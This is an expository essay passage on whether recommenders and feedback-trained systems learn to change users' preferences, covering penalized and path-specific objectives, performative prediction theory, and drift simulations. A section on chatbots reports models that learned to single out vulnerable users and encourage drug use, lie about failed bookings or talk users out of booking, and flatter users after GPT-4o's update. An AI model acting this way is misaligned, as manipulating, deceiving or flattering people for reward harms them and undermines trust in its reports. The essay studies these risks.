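The distance is large if the user picks things that suit their present tastes but would not have suited the tastes they would otherwise have had. Subtracting a third of the distance from each standard leaves an objective that gives equal weight to three terms:

r(u_now) + r(u_initial) + r(u_natural).

For example, an item with matches of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 on these three standards scores 1.2. An item with matches of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 scores 1.8, so it ranks higher even though it suits the user's current tastes less well.

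The table gives the results for recommenders trained with and without the penalty.

| Total engagement, measured by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| sum of all three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

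The penalty worked best with a long horizon, which let the recommender plan how to keep users near the safe standards. A recommender that plans is therefore not always more dangerous than one that does not, because the danger depends largely on what it is planning for.

The penalized recommender got about 30 percent less engagement than the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, and 8 percent less than the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but companies that run A/B tests to find improvements of less than 1 percent in watch time would probably not consider either figure slight. The penalized recommender also scored higher on users' initial tastes than on their current ones, so it was partly serving preferences they no longer had.

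A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly. The researchers suggest inferring them from logs of what people saw and chose, using a model that also predicts how tastes would develop under a different recommender. This requires an assumption about how people choose given their tastes. When the researchers tested the method on their simulated users, it ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the three-part sum for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, which moved users' tastes most. The estimate was 8.91, and the true value was 6.33. A company relying on such estimates might underestimate the shifts it was trying to detect.

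### Removing the incentive instead

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, described in the previous section, are an alternative to penalizing a recommender for changing people. They ensure that the recommender gains nothing by doing so.

The two remedies are mathematically close. With only its term for natural tastes, Carroll and colleagues' objective would resemble a path-specific objective that uses random recommendations as the default. Carroll and colleagues also keep a term for current tastes, which leaves the recommender some incentive to change users, and they rely on the other two terms to outweigh it.

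The remedies also differ in the baseline they use. Carroll and colleagues compare users with how they were at their first visit, or with how they would otherwise have changed since then. The general form of the path-specific method resets the baseline to the user's current tastes at every decision. Suppose someone's interests narrow a little each week as a side effect of accurate recommendations. The path-specific objective allows each small change, while Carroll and colleagues' penalty grows as the user moves further from the baseline. But their penalty also applies to changes that people welcome, such as coming to love opera through a streaming service.

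Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive is enough only if users' preferences are "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions and can think critically about them. But they also say that a recommender with no incentive to radicalize anyone will still radicalize a person if the posts that most interest them, given their current view of the world, happen to have that effect. Proving that a system is stable is an open problem.

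Where a simulation is available, the method adds fairly little training time, less than 15 percent in the authors' news experiment. It also lets designers decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. The authors protected readers' interests from influence but let the recommender affect who came back, on the assumption that it is acceptable for a news service to try to win loyal readers by serving them well.

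Both remedies still require deciding which changes in a person are acceptable. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should optimize when it can influence what people want. They found that each either could permit undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Chatbots provide some evidence from outside ranking, because developers can train them on users' reactions too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and 2 percent of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot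 learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data had mixed results. In a booking task, it stopped a chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

These experiments show that a learner can find a small group of people whose responses it can exploit. They are weaker evidence that a learner will change people, since the users who rewarded bad advice were already disposed to do so. The setting closest to Russell's argument had users who were undecided about doing something harmful. The chatbot learned to nudge them into it, because those who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and saw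 no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training.

A related problem arose with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because users in a small A/B test seemed to like it.

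This is good evidence that learning from user responses can produce behaviour the developer did not intend, but it doesn't show a plan to change users, since agreeable answers get approval immediately. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. If Russell is right, that remedy creates another risk, because a system rewarded for satisfaction months later could earn more reward by changing what satisfies people.

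Later work has examined when a learner singles out particular users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a chatbot on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the chatbot became 3 to 4 points more likely to side with posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. It did so for everyone, including those who asked it to be honest. When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the chatbot sided with validation-seekers at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of the others.

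Targeting therefore depended on what information the learner could get about each person. Recommenders usually have long records of individual behaviour, so they are closer to the second case. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used the first part of each session to collect such information.

A model can also adapt to its users without exploiting any weakness in them. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pairs of identical language models on synthetic feedback, one from a mostly Democratic audience and the other from a mostly Republican one. The two models in each pair then differed in their answers to 12 to 41 percent of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model used. Only the models changed in this training experiment. The audiences' opinions were held fixed, so it involved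 no steering of users.

### How the simulated users respond

The simulations make different assumptions about how people react to what they see, so the best way to influence users differs between them. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, right-wing posts make a left-wing user more interested in left-wing posts, so the recommender shows her right-wing posts first. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, people become more interested in whatever they see. Under that assumption, a recommender would strengthen a left-wing user's taste by showing her left-wing posts from the beginning, which is also what it would do if it were only serving the taste she already had. If opposing posts made people more moderate, Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender would lose clicks by showing those posts.

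Steering could be hard to detect on a real platform if exposure simply increases interest, because the logs of a recommender that steers could then look much like those of one that doesn't. A more suspicious pattern would be a long run of posts that a user dislikes, followed by a run of posts that she likes more than before.

Some newer simulations use language models to play the users, to avoid hand-written rules. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes simulated users that each have a profile of tastes, a short-term memory and a long-term memory. The language model periodically revises the profile based on what the user has seen. This allows richer changes than multiplying a probability by a factor, but it replaces an assumption that readers can inspect with the behavior of a language model, which may not match that of people.

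*PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users in conversations with language models. With humans, when either the user or the model became more sycophantic, the other did too. Simulated users were more sycophantic than humans from their first reply, and when they became more so, the model became less sycophantic in its next turn, the opposite of its response to humans. Recommenders are a different kind of system, but the result is a reason to be wary of using simulated users to predict how a feedback loop will develop.

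*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experimental evidence that even brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. They also trusted the sycophantic models more. This supports the premise that an AI system's output can change real users' attitudes, at least in the short term and for chatbots. The experiment did not test whether a system would learn to produce such changes for the sake of later rewards.

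The simulations show that an ordinary learning algorithm with a long enough horizon can find an incentive to change its users. Their designers had to build in that incentive by deciding how users respond and how much reward the algorithm gets from changed users. Only research on real people can establish whether recommendations change them in the ways and by the amounts that the argument requires.

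## The view that feedback causes drift without a goal

In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, even the short-sighted recommender changed its users' tastes, although its objective did not reward this. On the drift view, most of the effect of feedback arises this way. Each retraining fits the model to people's latest behaviour, the new model changes that behaviour slightly, and the next retraining fits the model to the changed behaviour. After many rounds, people and model can be far from where they began, although no step favoured that outcome.

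The main mathematical theory of this process is performative prediction, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. A prediction that a patient will die can be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that keeps her well, which makes the prediction self-negating. Recommenders are usually closer to the self-fulfilling case, because a video that the system expects people to watch gets a better place in the feed, which makes people more likely to watch it.

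### Stable and optimal predictions

The theory describes a model by its parameters, θ (theta). The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data people would produce if the company deployed the model with those parameters. Ordinary supervised learning assumes these data are the same for every θ. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error on one piece of data z, such as a click.

Perdomo and colleagues represent retraining as repeated risk minimization. In each round, the company collects data from people who are using the old model, then picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data:

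θ_new = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_old).

Here "argmin_θ" means the value of θ that makes the expression smallest, and E is the average. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once deployed:

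θ_PO = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The formulas differ only in the last term. The training program compares candidates on the same data to find a stable model, but to find an optimal one it has to evaluate each candidate on the data that candidate would bring about, so a model can also score better by changing people.

Suppose that a recommender predicts the probability, q, that someone will click on an item, and that it displays items with higher predictions more prominently. Suppose also that the true probability of a click is 0.3 + 0.5q. If the first model predicts 0.3, people click 45 percent of the time, so the retrained model predicts 0.45. The next two predictions are 0.525 and 0.5625, and with further retraining the predictions approach 0.6, where people click as often as the model predicts.

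The average squared error has two parts. One is the squared gap between the prediction and the true click probability, p. The other, p(1 − p), comes from the randomness of individual clicks, which no prediction can remove.

| Prediction | Click probability | Error from the gap | Error from randomness | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
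| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 (optimal) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The optimal prediction is 1, even though it is too high, because it raises the click probability to 0.8 and so makes clicks less random. If the company deployed that prediction, people would click 80 percent of the time, and retraining would lower the prediction to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, moving back toward 0.6. Retraining fits the model to users as they currently behave, whereas optimizing the error after deployment would raise the prediction from 0.6 to 1, steering users toward more predictable behavior.

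Making clicks more predictable can mean reducing them. If the click probability were 0.1 + 0.5q, where q is the predicted probability, retraining would settle at a prediction of 0.2, with an error of 0.16. Predicting 0 would minimize the error, lowering it to 0.10 and the click probability to 0.1. A system that optimized its deployed error would therefore rank this item low, because clicks are easier to predict when they are rare.

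Users can click more without their preferences changing. The distribution map combines every way a model affects the data, so a gap between the stable and optimal points shows that a system could gain by influencing behaviour, but not that it could gain by influencing preferences.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if people do not react too strongly to changes in the model. They measure the strength of the reaction with a number ε (epsilon). The data that two models bring about may differ by at most ε times the difference between the models. For clicks on one item, the difference in the data is the difference in click probability, so ε is 0.5 in the example above.

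Two further numbers describe the loss function. The first, γ (gamma, here unrelated to the discount factor), is the least curvature of the loss: the larger it is, the more sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. The second, β (beta), limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. Retraining converges if

ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1. With an ε of 0.5, the distance at least halves every round, which matches the sequence 0.3, 0.45, 0.525.

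Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces outcomes of 1, so the retrained model predicts 1. That produces outcomes of 0, and the predictions keep alternating forever. A navigation app could behave a little like this if predicting that a road would be clear sent every driver there.

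A second theorem limits the room for steering. The distance between any stable point and any optimal point is at most

2L_zε/γ,

where L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the click example L_z is 1, so the limit is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. When people hardly react to the model, ε is close to 0 and the two points almost coincide. A company then has little to gain from steering, and ordinary retraining finds nearly the best model there is.

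These theorems do not transfer directly to industrial recommenders because they require a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, and the large neural networks that rank videos do not have one. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of their conditions is dropped, retraining can fail to converge.

Performative power is a related measure of how far a firm can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that a firm with little of it cannot do better than ordinary supervised learning on the data it observes. A monopoly can have a great deal, but in the simple market the paper analyses, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can end up with none, because users who dislike one firm's demands can switch to the other. The paper also proposes estimating a lower bound on a recommender's performative power from the causal effect of moving an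 item to a different position on the screen. By this measure, how far a firm can steer its users depends on the market as well as the learning algorithm.

### Strong influence and a weak signal

On a real feed, the model's influence may be too large for Perdomo and colleagues' condition to hold. Hardt (2026) studies this case in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. In his example, the outcome is how long people watch a video, and the stable signal might be the video's quality. The model's prediction also affects watch time, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

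In symbols, the average watch time for a video is a × f* + b × f, where f* is the stable signal, f is the current prediction, and a and b are the strengths of the two influences. Retraining with squared error sets the new prediction equal to this average:

f_new = a × f* + b × f_old.

The click example has the same form, with a × f* = 0.3 and b = 0.5. If b is less than 1, the predictions settle at a × f*/(1 − b), and each round multiplies their distance from that point by b.

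In one of Hardt's cases, item quality determines 10 percent of the outcome (a = 0.1) and display ranking determines 90 percent (b = 0.9). The predictions settle at 0.1 × f*/0.1, which equals f*, and their distance from f* shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each round. In an invented example, a good documentary merits 10 minutes of watching and a weak one merits 4, but the first model predicts 2 minutes for the good one and 9 for the weak one.

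| Retraining rounds | Good documentary | Weak documentary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 22 | 9.2 | 4.5 |

The ranking is correct after eight rounds, and about 90% of the original error is gone after 22. On a system that retrains every hour, as Instagram's Explore does, 22 rounds take less than a day, but only if viewers' responses fully reflect each new ranking within the hour.

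The speed also depends on which data the company keeps. Hardt calculates this for language models trained on a mixture of human text and text from earlier models. If each new model trains only on the latest mixture, and a tenth of that is human text, the error is again multiplied by 0.9 each round. If each model instead trains on a growing pool of all the mixtures so far, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. If the same arithmetic applies to a recommender that trains on its whole history, its early errors would fade very slowly.

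If b is 1 or more, the predictions feed on themselves. With a b of 1.2, for example, a video's predicted watch time grows by a fifth or more each round. Hardt's remedy is regularization, a penalty on large predictions that engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data. With a penalty of strength δ (delta), the update becomes

f_new = (a × f* + b × f_old)/(1 + δ).

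The distance to the fixed point now changes by a factor of b/(1 + δ) per round, so a large enough penalty makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. With a b of 1.2 and a δ of 1.4, the distance halves each round. The predictions then settle at a × f*/(1 + δ − b), which is the wrong size. If a is 0.1, they are a twelfth of the stable signal. The order of the videos is still correct, which may be enough for ranking. But the size matters if the score adds up predictions of several responses, as it does on Explore, because shrinking the predicted watch times but not the predicted likes would change the ranking.

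Normalization is an alternative that doesn't require choosing a penalty. After each retraining, the engineers rescale the predictions to a fixed total size before deploying them. Hardt treats the predictions and the stable signal as two arrows and measures the angle between them. Each round multiplies the tangent of half this angle by at most b/(a + b). If a is 0.1, this limit is 0.9 when b is 0.9, and 0.99 when b is 9.9. Stronger feedback (a larger b) therefore slows convergence but doesn't prevent it, unless the first predictions point in exactly the opposite direction to the stable signal.

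These results favour the drift view in an unexpected way. Even when a model's influence dominates the data, retraining does not necessarily move users in an arbitrary direction. Under Hardt's assumptions, it leads back to something the model did not create.

However, feedback is sure to preserve the order of the videos only if it affects them all equally. Suppose a sensational clip has a stable component, a × f*, worth 1 minute, and a lecture has one worth 3. If b is 0.9 for the clip and 0.5 for the lecture, their predictions settle at 1/0.1 = 10 minutes and 3/0.5 = 6 minutes. The clip ranks first because it responds more to promotion. If δ is 1, they settle at 0.9 and 2 minutes instead, and the lecture ranks first. Hardt's equations allow for such differences, and he notes that the stable point then may not lie in the direction of the stable signal.

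Hardt also shows that an engineer can calculate b from three successive models. In the table above, the prediction for the good documentary rises from 2 to 2.8 minutes and then to 3.52. The first change is 0.8 and the second is 0.72, which is 0.9 times as large, so b is 0.9. The engineer could then calculate the stable point without waiting for retraining to reach it. The company would also learn from b how its predictions change people's behaviour, which it would need to know to look for the optimal point instead.

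### If tastes move too

Hardt's argument depends on a part of the outcome that the model does not affect. A video's picture quality might be such a part, but a viewer's interest in the video's subject may not be if months of recommendations can change that interest.

Perdomo and colleagues make a related assumption, that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. People who remember what they have seen may violate it. After a year of a sports-heavy feed, a reader will probably respond to a given front page differently than she would have at the start. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes later work that relaxes this assumption and proves that retraining still converges in some settings where the data change over time, provided that people's reactions are not too sensitive. Hardt proves that if feedback is weak enough, or the penalty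 large enough, the effect of the first model fades even when the stable signal keeps changing. But his proof compares two starting models under the same sequence of changes, so it does not cover tastes that change differently because the starting models were different.

Extending the watch-time example shows why this matters. Suppose a viewer's taste for documentaries corresponds to 4 minutes of watch time and the first model predicts 9. As before, 90 percent of the next watch time depends on the prediction and 10 percent on taste. If her taste is fixed, the prediction falls to 4. But if her taste also moves a tenth of the way towards the prediction each round, the two converge at 6.5 minutes. If the first model had predicted 2 minutes, they would have converged at 3. Her taste drifts to a value that depends on the first prediction, and no part of the process favours 6.5 over 3.

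If each round also brings the viewer's taste a tenth of the way back towards its original value of 4, taste and prediction both return to 4, whatever the first prediction was. The return is slow, and their distance from 4 eventually shrinks by only about 4 percent a round. Even a weak pull towards her original taste brings both back, because the prediction follows her taste. Hardt's conclusion can therefore still hold when tastes change, if something outside the loop keeps pulling them back towards a fixed value.

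Theorists disagree about whether to include such an anchor. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) includes one, citing psychological work on people's tendency to return to a baseline. In its model, each opinion is a number between −1 and 1, and after every click it becomes a weighted average of the user's innate opinion, her current opinion, her neighbours' opinions and the recommendation. Take a user without neighbours whose innate opinion is 0 and who always clicks on posts at 1. If her innate opinion has a weight of 0.4 and her current opinion and the recommendation each have 0.3, she settles at 0.43 rather than 1, and she stays there only as long as she keeps clicking.

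Users in the model can also resist. A reactive user lowers her probability of clicking whenever her opinion has moved more than a certain distance from the innate opinion she started with. If the recommendations and her neighbours' views are far enough from that innate opinion, she eventually stops clicking, though the recommendations can still influence her through neighbours who click. In the company's logs, her resistance would look like a loss of interest.

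In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, an early and influential DeepMind study, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall without limit, with no anchor holding it near its starting value. They prove that if the system keeps showing the item, and the interest always has some chance of rising further when it is high and of falling further when it is low, then it will almost surely move arbitrarily far from where it started. If the average push in each direction also stays above some minimum, the interest goes to one extreme and never comes back. They call this degeneration.

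They then simulated five recommenders, each showing a user five items per step for 5,000 steps. One chose items at random, and two were standard bandit algorithms that learned from clicks. An "oracle" was given the user's exact current interests and showed her the five items she liked most. The fifth, the "optimal oracle", showed the items whose appeal would grow fastest with repeated exposure, which maximizes clicks in the long run. Interests degenerated fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the ordinary oracle, the two bandits and the random recommender.

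Only the optimal oracle chooses items for their effect on later interest, so only the extra speed it adds to the drift resembles steering. The ordinary oracle chooses items only for the current click, yet it still drives the user's interests to extremes. Its perfect accuracy worsens the drift because it keeps showing users what they already like, which strengthens those interests. Even random recommendations cause slow degeneration in this model, so much of the effect comes from the model's assumption about people. Jiang and colleagues propose continually adding new items so that the system never has to show any one of them too often. Video feeds constantly add new clips, but the result also applies to categories, and a feed can show the same category for years.

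### Simulated shops and cities

Newer simulations start from records of real behaviour. Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two more years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. For each purchase, the simulated customer either picked from the recommendations or chose unaided. The researchers varied the share of purchases made from recommendations, called the adoption rate, from 0 to 1.

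They measured concentration by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if they all go to one item. At the end of the simulation, individual customers' purchases were 11 to 35 percent less concentrated with full adoption than with none, depending on the algorithm. But for most algorithms, purchases across the whole shop became more concentrated because more customers bought the same items, and collective diversity fell by up to 28 percent.

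One algorithm, LightGCN, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items and increased the overlap between customers' purchases by as much as 110 percent. Another, NeuMF, reduced the overlap by up to 33 percent. Both were designed to predict purchases, and neither was rewarded for purchases that its recommendations would later cause. These changes are therefore drift, and their direction depended on technical details of the algorithm.

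*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, added music listening and tracked the changes month by month. In the shop, the effect on overall concentration was again large for some algorithms. Under SpectralCF, for example, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In music, the coefficient changed much less. The rise in concentration slowed over time in both settings, which suggests that the feedback loop was approaching a stable state.

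The monthly figures also showed individual customers' choices narrowing over time at every adoption rate. The paper attributes this to the feedback loop, but the narrowing also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. The simulation can therefore produce what looks like a filter bubble without recommendations. A more likely cause of the narrowing is the rule for unaided choices, which draws 40 percent of the options from the customer's own past purchases and another 40 percent from current bestsellers. At higher adoption rates, individual choices were more varied from the start and then narrowed at a similar pace.

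The clearest evidence about retraining itself comes from Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*. They simulated 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four American metropolitan areas, basing their daily schedules on phone location records. Whenever a resident went out to eat, an algorithm suggested 20 places within reach that still had room. The researchers ran each algorithm twice, retraining it weekly in one run and training it only at the start in the other. Each run covered about three simulated years.

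With retraining, 21 to 71 percent of food venues had no visits from the simulated residents in the final months, depending on the city and the algorithm. Without retraining, 5 to 30 percent had none. Retraining accounted for 55 to 75 percent of the loss in every case. This happens because the algorithms learn from the previous four months of visits, so a venue that nobody visits in that time drops out of the data and the system stops recommending it, although no algorithm gains anything from its disappearance.

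Retraining also changed whom people met. The researchers measured segregation by how unevenly each person's time in venues was divided among people from four income groups. An algorithm that recommends the places a person already visits most made residents 15 to 21 percent more segregated by income than they were in reality, and about three-quarters of that increase came from retraining. Two algorithms that rely more on other people's visits made residents less segregated, and retraining strengthened that effect too. The algorithm that increased segregation was the most accurate at predicting past visits, so a company that chose by accuracy would choose it without intending to increase segregation.

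These findings do not contradict Hardt's theorem, in which retraining recovers the quality of each item even under strong feedback, because two of his assumptions fail in the simulated cities. Hardt assumes that every kind of item keeps some chance of appearing in the data, but a restaurant that nobody visits disappears from the data. He also assumes a stable signal, but in the main version of the simulation every resident follows the recommendations on every food trip, so their choices of venue reveal almost nothing about what they would have picked unaided. Real diners ignore many suggestions, so the results probably overstate the losses. The simulation also leaves out changes in taste, and a venue that loses its simulated visitors may still have others.

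Weng and colleagues tested a remedy that adds a bonus for less popular venues to each algorithm's score. In Boston, it cut the number of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 percent and lowered the algorithms' accuracy on past visits by less than 15 percent. A fixed rule like this suits a system that drifts without a goal. The algorithms kept retraining with the bonus in place for three simulated years, but none had a goal that depended on which restaurants survived, so retraining created no incentive to circumvent it.

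### Drift that lowers the score

Some drift may harm the company's own results. Samsun Knight, a marketing researcher at the University of Toronto, models such a case in *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. As Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, the model assumes that people enjoy a style of music more as they get to know it, but eventually tire of it.

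A recommender can go wrong in this model by treating engagement as a measure of fixed quality. Suppose a listener rates song A at 8 out of 10 after a week's rest but only 3 if she also heard it the week before, while she always rates song B at 5. The recommender plays A for three weeks and records ratings of 8, 3 and 3. A's average of 4.7 is below 5, so the recommender switches to B and stays there, predicting a rating of 5 and getting it every week. Because it no longer plays A, it gets no data showing that she would rate A at 8 again, or that alternating the two songs would average 6.5. Knight calls such a state a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the platform's predictions are accurate as long as it keeps behaving the same way.

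A platform that accounts for the effect of familiarity can also misjudge music if it measures engagement over too short a period. Knight points out that early hip-hop put off many listeners who were used to disco and funk. A test lasting a few weeks would have recorded low engagement, and the platform would have stopped promoting the music before listeners had time to learn to like it.

Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials. The recommender that treated familiarity as quality eventually stopped recommending anything new. Moderate prediction errors made listeners better off in the long run because they heard their favourites less often and more unfamiliar music. Large errors made them worse off. No real listeners took part, and the results depend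 on assumptions about how enjoyment rises and falls.

Knight's two-song example helps distinguish drift from steering. The recommender is scored on engagement, and the feedback loop leaves engagement at 5 a week when 6.5 was available. A system that keeps fitting its own data could easily produce that result, but a long-term plan to raise engagement would not. If researchers found a real platform wearing out its users' favourites in this way, that would be evidence against far-sighted steering on that platform.

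Knight recommends that platforms experiment more, judge results over longer periods and model how their own past recommendations have shaped what people enjoy. The last two changes would let a company see that it should stop recommending song A for a while. They would also create the long-term incentive that Russell worries about, to shape people's tastes.

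## The view that users and companies do the steering

Sceptics of Russell's argument can accept that feeds and their users change together. Some think the extra engagement from changing people is too small for any recommender to find. Others think people already wanted what the feed shows them, and others think any goal in the system belongs to the company. Evidence against one of these arguments may not weaken the other two.

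### A weak signal

According to the weak-signal argument, a recommender could in principle gain by changing what people want, but the gain would be small compared with that from finding things they already like. Changing what someone wants is also difficult, and so many other things affect whether a person clicks that any gain would be impossible to distinguish from their effects.

Engagement data are noisy. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that people engage with less than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. He attributes this to people being unpredictable, not to bad algorithms. He adds that companies have no good way to connect a decision about a single post with its long-term effects, and a recommender would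 need that connection to steer.

Some invented numbers illustrate the scale of the problem. Suppose people click on 1 percent of posts, and matching posts better to their existing tastes would raise this to 1.2 percent. To distinguish that improvement from chance, a company has to show roughly 20,000 posts with each version of its recommender. If changing people's tastes would raise the rate only to 1.01 percent, the company has to show about 8 million with each version. One person who sees 200 posts a day would take more than a century to see that many.

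But a platform with a million such users shows 8 million posts in about an hour. The number it actually needs is higher, because one person's clicks resemble each other and the platform still has to work out which earlier recommendations had an effect. Even so, noise alone doesn't protect the users of a very large platform.

Small effects can also accumulate without anyone detecting them. A farmer who keeps seed from the heaviest plants every year will breed heavier plants without knowing anything about genes. Suppose one version of a recommender changes users in a way that raises its score, but only by a tenth of the typical random error in an A/B test. If the company always keeps the higher-scoring version, it will choose this one about 54 percent of the time, or about 540 times in 1,000 such choices. This can happen without the model representing the effect or the engineers knowing about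 it. But the effect has to appear while the test is running, and later versions have to preserve it.

The comparison with existing tastes is harder to answer. Suppose a recommender spends a month showing someone less suitable posts, which she clicks on 1 percent of the time instead of 1.2 percent, and this permanently raises her click rate by 0.01 percentage points. At 200 posts a day, the recommender loses 12 clicks in that month and gains 0.6 in each later month. It would take 20 months to break even, and a learning algorithm has little chance of discovering such a strategy.

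But if two posts are equally appealing today, the recommender loses no clicks by choosing the one with the better long-term effect. The weak-signal argument is therefore strong against strategies that lose clicks at first, like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the recommender shows partisans posts they dislike, but much weaker against steering that also brings clicks now.

Companies can detect some slow effects if they look for them. According to Narayanan, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Finding this took an unusually long test, and what changed was users' habits, not necessarily their tastes.

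The most direct evidence against the weak-signal argument would come from retraining a deployed recommender with Farquhar and colleagues' reward, which leaves out gains from changing people. If its recommendations changed, the signal must have been strong enough to learn from. Sceptics already grant that the incentive exists, so they could only argue that the effect on users was small.

### What people look for

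According to the demand argument, people already seek out what recommenders supposedly push them towards. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed behavioural research and concluded that algorithms are not largely responsible for people's exposure to false and inflammatory content. Average exposure is low, and most of it is among a small fringe who are strongly motivated to find such material. Co-author David Rothschild, an economist, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

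Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, use supply and demand to explain the site's political videos. Starting a channel is cheap, and recommendations match creators with the audiences who like them, so YouTube can sustain many small political communities. Munger and Phillips found that viewing of far-right videos had been falling since mid-2017, before YouTube began demoting such videos in January 2019. The demotion therefore can't have started the decline, although earlier changes to the algorithm might have. They acknowledge that researchers can't be sure how much view counts reflect viewers' interest and how much they reflect promotion by the algorithm.

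In later work, Munger gives a larger role to feedback between people. He argues in *YouTube Apparatus* (2024) that audiences and creators radicalize each other, because creators can quickly see from likes, views and comments what their audience wants. On this account the creators do the learning, and unlike most ranking models they can plan months ahead.

National trends also fit the demand argument better than the idea that algorithms are the main cause of polarization. In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, Williams cites research showing that US polarization between 1996 and 2016 rose most among older people, who were the least likely to use social media. He also cites a study of twelve countries over four decades, which found that hostility towards opposing parties fell in half of them, including during the years when social media spread. These comparisons concern whole countries, though, and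 a recommender could change many of its users without reversing a national trend.

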